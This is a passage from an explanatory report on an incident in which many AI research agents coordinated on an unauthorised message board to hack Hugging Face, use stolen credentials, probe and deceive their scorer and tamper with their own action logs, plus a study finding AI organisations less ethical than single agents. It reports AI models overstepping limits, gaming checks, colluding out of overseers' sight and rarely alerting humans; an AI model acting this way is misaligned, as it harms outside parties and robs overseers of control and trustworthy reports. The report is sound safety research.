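Wijk and colleagues think that most of the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Fortune (2026) had reported in July that the agents searched Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass, and OpenAI's technical report also describes an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues judged that the main target was the scorer for about 60 of the 100 agents and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30, but they found the two motives hard to tell apart and had no time to check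 the classifications in detail. Their explanation makes sense for agents that were already convinced their task was impossible, because those agents wouldn't have expected to find a solution to steal.

The agents often recognised that they were breaking the rules. One wrote that its user had authorised an attack only on the test software, not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was out of scope, then wrote: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found no agent that had concluded that hacking Hugging Face was part of the task, but they searched only a sample of the transcripts for this.

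Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% took part, some perhaps only briefly. The share of all such agents that would attack a company if they could may be different, since the roughly 1,200 that reached the board, out of tens of thousands running, were disproportionately those with hopeless tasks and plenty of time to look for a way out.

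One agent realised that another was probably uploading malicious datasets to Hugging Face, judged this to be wrong and refused to take part. Others set narrower limits. One decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines because of the ethical risk, but kept using the stolen credentials. Another asked the group whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. A fellow agent vetoed this as manipulation of a real person, and the agent that had asked obeyed, even though both were using a hacked computer at the time.

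Objections like these rarely changed what agents did, and none of the agents alerted a human. The investigators found only three to six that considered it. Some of those thought reporting the attack wasn't their job, and others saw no way to reach anyone. Some agents also tampered with the records of their own actions, mostly to deceive the automated scorer. The investigators found little sign of plans to hide from people.

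### Dividing the work

The agent that took over the first agent's notes on 9 July became an important coordinator. It sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of those on the board while it was active, and the recipients often passed parts of the work on. Investigators picked 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with it. During the attack, other coordinators took over and assigned agents to separate "lanes".

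The agents also developed rules for sharing work. An agent could own a project, tell others to hold off, or veto a plan. In one case, a shared file disappeared while its owner was unresponsive. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to use it because only the owner was supposed to replace the file. The teammate looked up how the group had dealt with a similar case, announced a countdown, and restored the file when nobody objected, for which the owner later thanked it.

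At other times, the rules failed. One agent proposed a risky step and gave the others about 40 seconds to veto it. Another found that somebody had overwritten its work despite its order to hold, and wrote that the culprit was either reckless or malicious. The main coordinator complained of "too many duplicate efforts". A third agent mistakenly posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted action. Agents then began signing important messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have trusted a signature without checking it.

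The agents also saw patterns that weren't there. Their environments sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from the gap between two earlier waves. It persuaded others to speed up their plans, but the restarts didn't come when it predicted.

By 13 July, the agents still hadn't found a general way to deceive the scorer. Wijk and colleagues believe the group achieved several things that no single agent could have, but they can't tell how much the coordination helped and how much it distracted the agents from their goal.

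### Agents that risked their own tasks

OpenAI's agents shared their discoveries freely without being told to cooperate. The investigators saw no sign of free-riding, where an agent benefits from the others' work without contributing. By contrast, some of the agents that Yadav and colleagues told to cooperate withheld information, even though they would have lost nothing by sharing it.

Some agents even risked their own results on experiments that could crash their environment or make their task unsolvable, but would give the others useful information. The coordinator had recruiters look for agents with little budget left. One recruit was told to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". Another promised to take part and then tried to delay for two hours. A fellow agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would save hundreds of others, and it appears to have given in.

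Many recruits had less to lose from the sacrifice than it seems, because they had already seen the answer obtained through the shortcut and thought the scorer would fail them for it. One wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero," and called the sacrifice "rational."

Suppose an agent believes it has a 5% chance of passing, and that an experiment would raise the chances of 300 others by 0.1 percentage points each. The experiment would lose 0.05 expected passes and gain 0.3, so the agent should volunteer if it counts every pass equally and refuse if it cares only about its own score. The recruits' choices therefore still suggest some concern for the group, but they don't show that an agent with a good chance of passing would have done the same. The agent that first proposed one type of experiment backed out of its own attempt because it thought the risk to its task was too high.

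OpenAI suggests that this willingness to help came from training. It had trained the research model to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool. When it later reviewed the training records, it found rare cases in which agents had improvised their own channels instead, and training had reinforced the habit. The agents may therefore have been using a skill OpenAI had taught them in a setting where it didn't want them to. Most of them also ran on the same model, but it isn't clear whether that made them more willing to help one another.

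### What the investigators could and couldn't establish

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so they relied heavily on AI agents to read them. They tried to trace 100 random messages to the actions that produced them, and found the exact action for 93. They estimate that their data cover slightly more than 90% of the activity on the board.

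The AI analysis is a greater weakness than the missing data. The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. They made mistakes that the investigators sometimes noticed only much later, and they tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. One described a change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that it was malicious or deceptive. The investigators noticed no outright lies, but they aren't confident that they would have.

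The investigators also couldn't run new tests on the research model, because OpenAI had restricted access to it. The agreed scope excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report and limited the number of verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning. The investigators took no payment, though they used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They admit they considered that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, but they stand by their conclusions.

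### Rare accident or step towards a takeover?

OpenAI attributes the incident to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal. Its data support part of this explanation, since agents were more likely to join the board when their tasks were harder and when they had more time to reason.

But some of these factors don't look rare. OpenAI's review found that cheating and attempts to break out of set limits had become more common during training. In one training task, an agent that had to recreate a program without seeing the original found a way to copy it, and was rewarded for the perfect match. Several OpenAI researchers told the investigators that the models had tended to set up unauthorised message boards since at least May. Agents from other companies have also set up such boards.

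OpenAI also says that its commercial products have more safeguards. In preliminary tests after the incident, its production software and instructions reduced the tendency to break into outside systems during ExploitGym to less than 1% of its earlier level. If that result holds up, the behaviour depended heavily on the setting, as it did in the simulated fisheries and international crises. The result would be less reassuring about developers' own research, where they often test models without those safeguards.

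Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, offers a far more alarming interpretation as her personal view. She thinks the incident is more than halfway from the single-agent cheating known six months earlier to an AI takeover. She points to the number of agents, their ambition and their willingness to continue one another's work. She thinks that within another six months, agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden operation inside an AI company. Such an operation could then draw in newer models and gradually gain control of the company. She does not predict a full takeover within that time.

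Some critics doubt that the means for a takeover will exist so soon. Others ask why OpenAI didn't test the agents on machines with no connection to anything else. Another objection is to calling the agents rogue, because they may just have been trying very hard to complete their task, and messages and deception were useful for that. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face took a similar view when he told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

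The agents' behaviour partly fits this last objection. They showed little interest in hiding from people, which would be strange if they had planned to survive the test. But the goal of completing the task doesn't explain why agents gave up their own chances to help others, and the attack was no less serious for Hugging Face because the agents were pursuing a test score. Cotra accepts that they weren't trying hard to be secretive, but she is concerned that later agents may try harder.

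### A conflict with the agents' principal

The incident was collusion in the sense used here, because the agents cooperated against the wishes of their principal, OpenAI. OpenAI was one of the victims, whereas the owners of pricing programs usually profit when those programs collude. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

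Agreement between the agents' goals and OpenAI's could have prevented the attack. Agents that wanted to pass only by the permitted method would have submitted nothing when their task was impossible, and they wouldn't have needed to know anything about the scorer.

The effect of greater competence is less clear. Agents that knew how OpenAI scored the test could have submitted their answers and left Hugging Face alone, but they would still have cheated, and perhaps nobody would have noticed. Even very capable agents might have believed the paper, because they had no safe way to check it. If they had believed it, their skill would probably have made the attack faster and better organised.

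### Are groups less ethical than single agents?

Many agents were already trying to cheat before they found the board, and nobody can rerun that week with the same agents kept apart to see how they would have behaved. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) made such a comparison under much tamer conditions in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and they mainly tested its Claude models.

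The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to single agents and to "AI organisations", in which agents with different roles work towards a common goal. In ten of the tasks, a consultancy had to write a business proposal. The researchers based these ten on cases in which US agencies had taken action against companies. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits. The lender Countrywide had increased its profits through discriminatory lending, which led to a $335 million settlement.

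The other two tasks involved writing software. One program had to recommend news articles that would attract the most views, and the researchers had set up the task so that misinformation was more popular. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one.

A language model scored the proposals for business value and ethics, using an ethics scale based on the published principles that Anthropic uses to train Claude. The researchers measured the software's business value by views and costs, and its ethics by the share of misinformation and missed sepsis cases.

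With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations did better than single agents at business but worse at ethics. On the consultancy tasks, their ethics score was 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and each refusal received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points without the refusals. People who rated 74 of the proposals without knowing their origin also found the organisations' work less ethical, by 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap in the language model's ratings was 0.43 for the same comparison, so the model may have exaggerated a real difference.

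The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and ethical concerns that weren't written into a task tended to get lost. An agent that calculated financial projections, for instance, didn't consider whether the plan was legal. Agents that did object were ineffective because the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them. Similarly, in the Hugging Face attack, the agent that refused removed only itself, and hundreds of others carried on.

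In the software teams, agents reviewed one another's work but often approved it without much thought. One agent had written a fairly balanced way to rank news articles, yet it approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Shen and colleagues report that adding reviews didn't close the gap. These explanations come mostly from reading transcripts, so they are less certain than the gap itself.

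A newer model removed most of the problem in two of the three settings. The table shows the organisations' scores minus single agents' scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Setting | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 | +0.550 | +0.062 |
| News recommendations | −0.142 | −0.142 | +0.087 | +0.098 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 | +0.163 | +0.013 |

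In the news task, Opus 4.5 made single agents and organisations more ethical by the same amount, so the ethical gap remained. In the other two settings, the organisations lost most of their business advantage along with their ethical disadvantage. They may therefore have been effective partly because they were willing to propose things that a single agent would not.

The result also depends on the model's developer. Claude Sonnet 4 showed a similarly large gap, but OpenAI's models did not consistently show one. With GPT-4.1, single agents and organisations both scored low on ethics. Organisations built on GPT-5-mini did much worse at business than single agents, because the model struggled with basic instructions such as sending emails in the right format.
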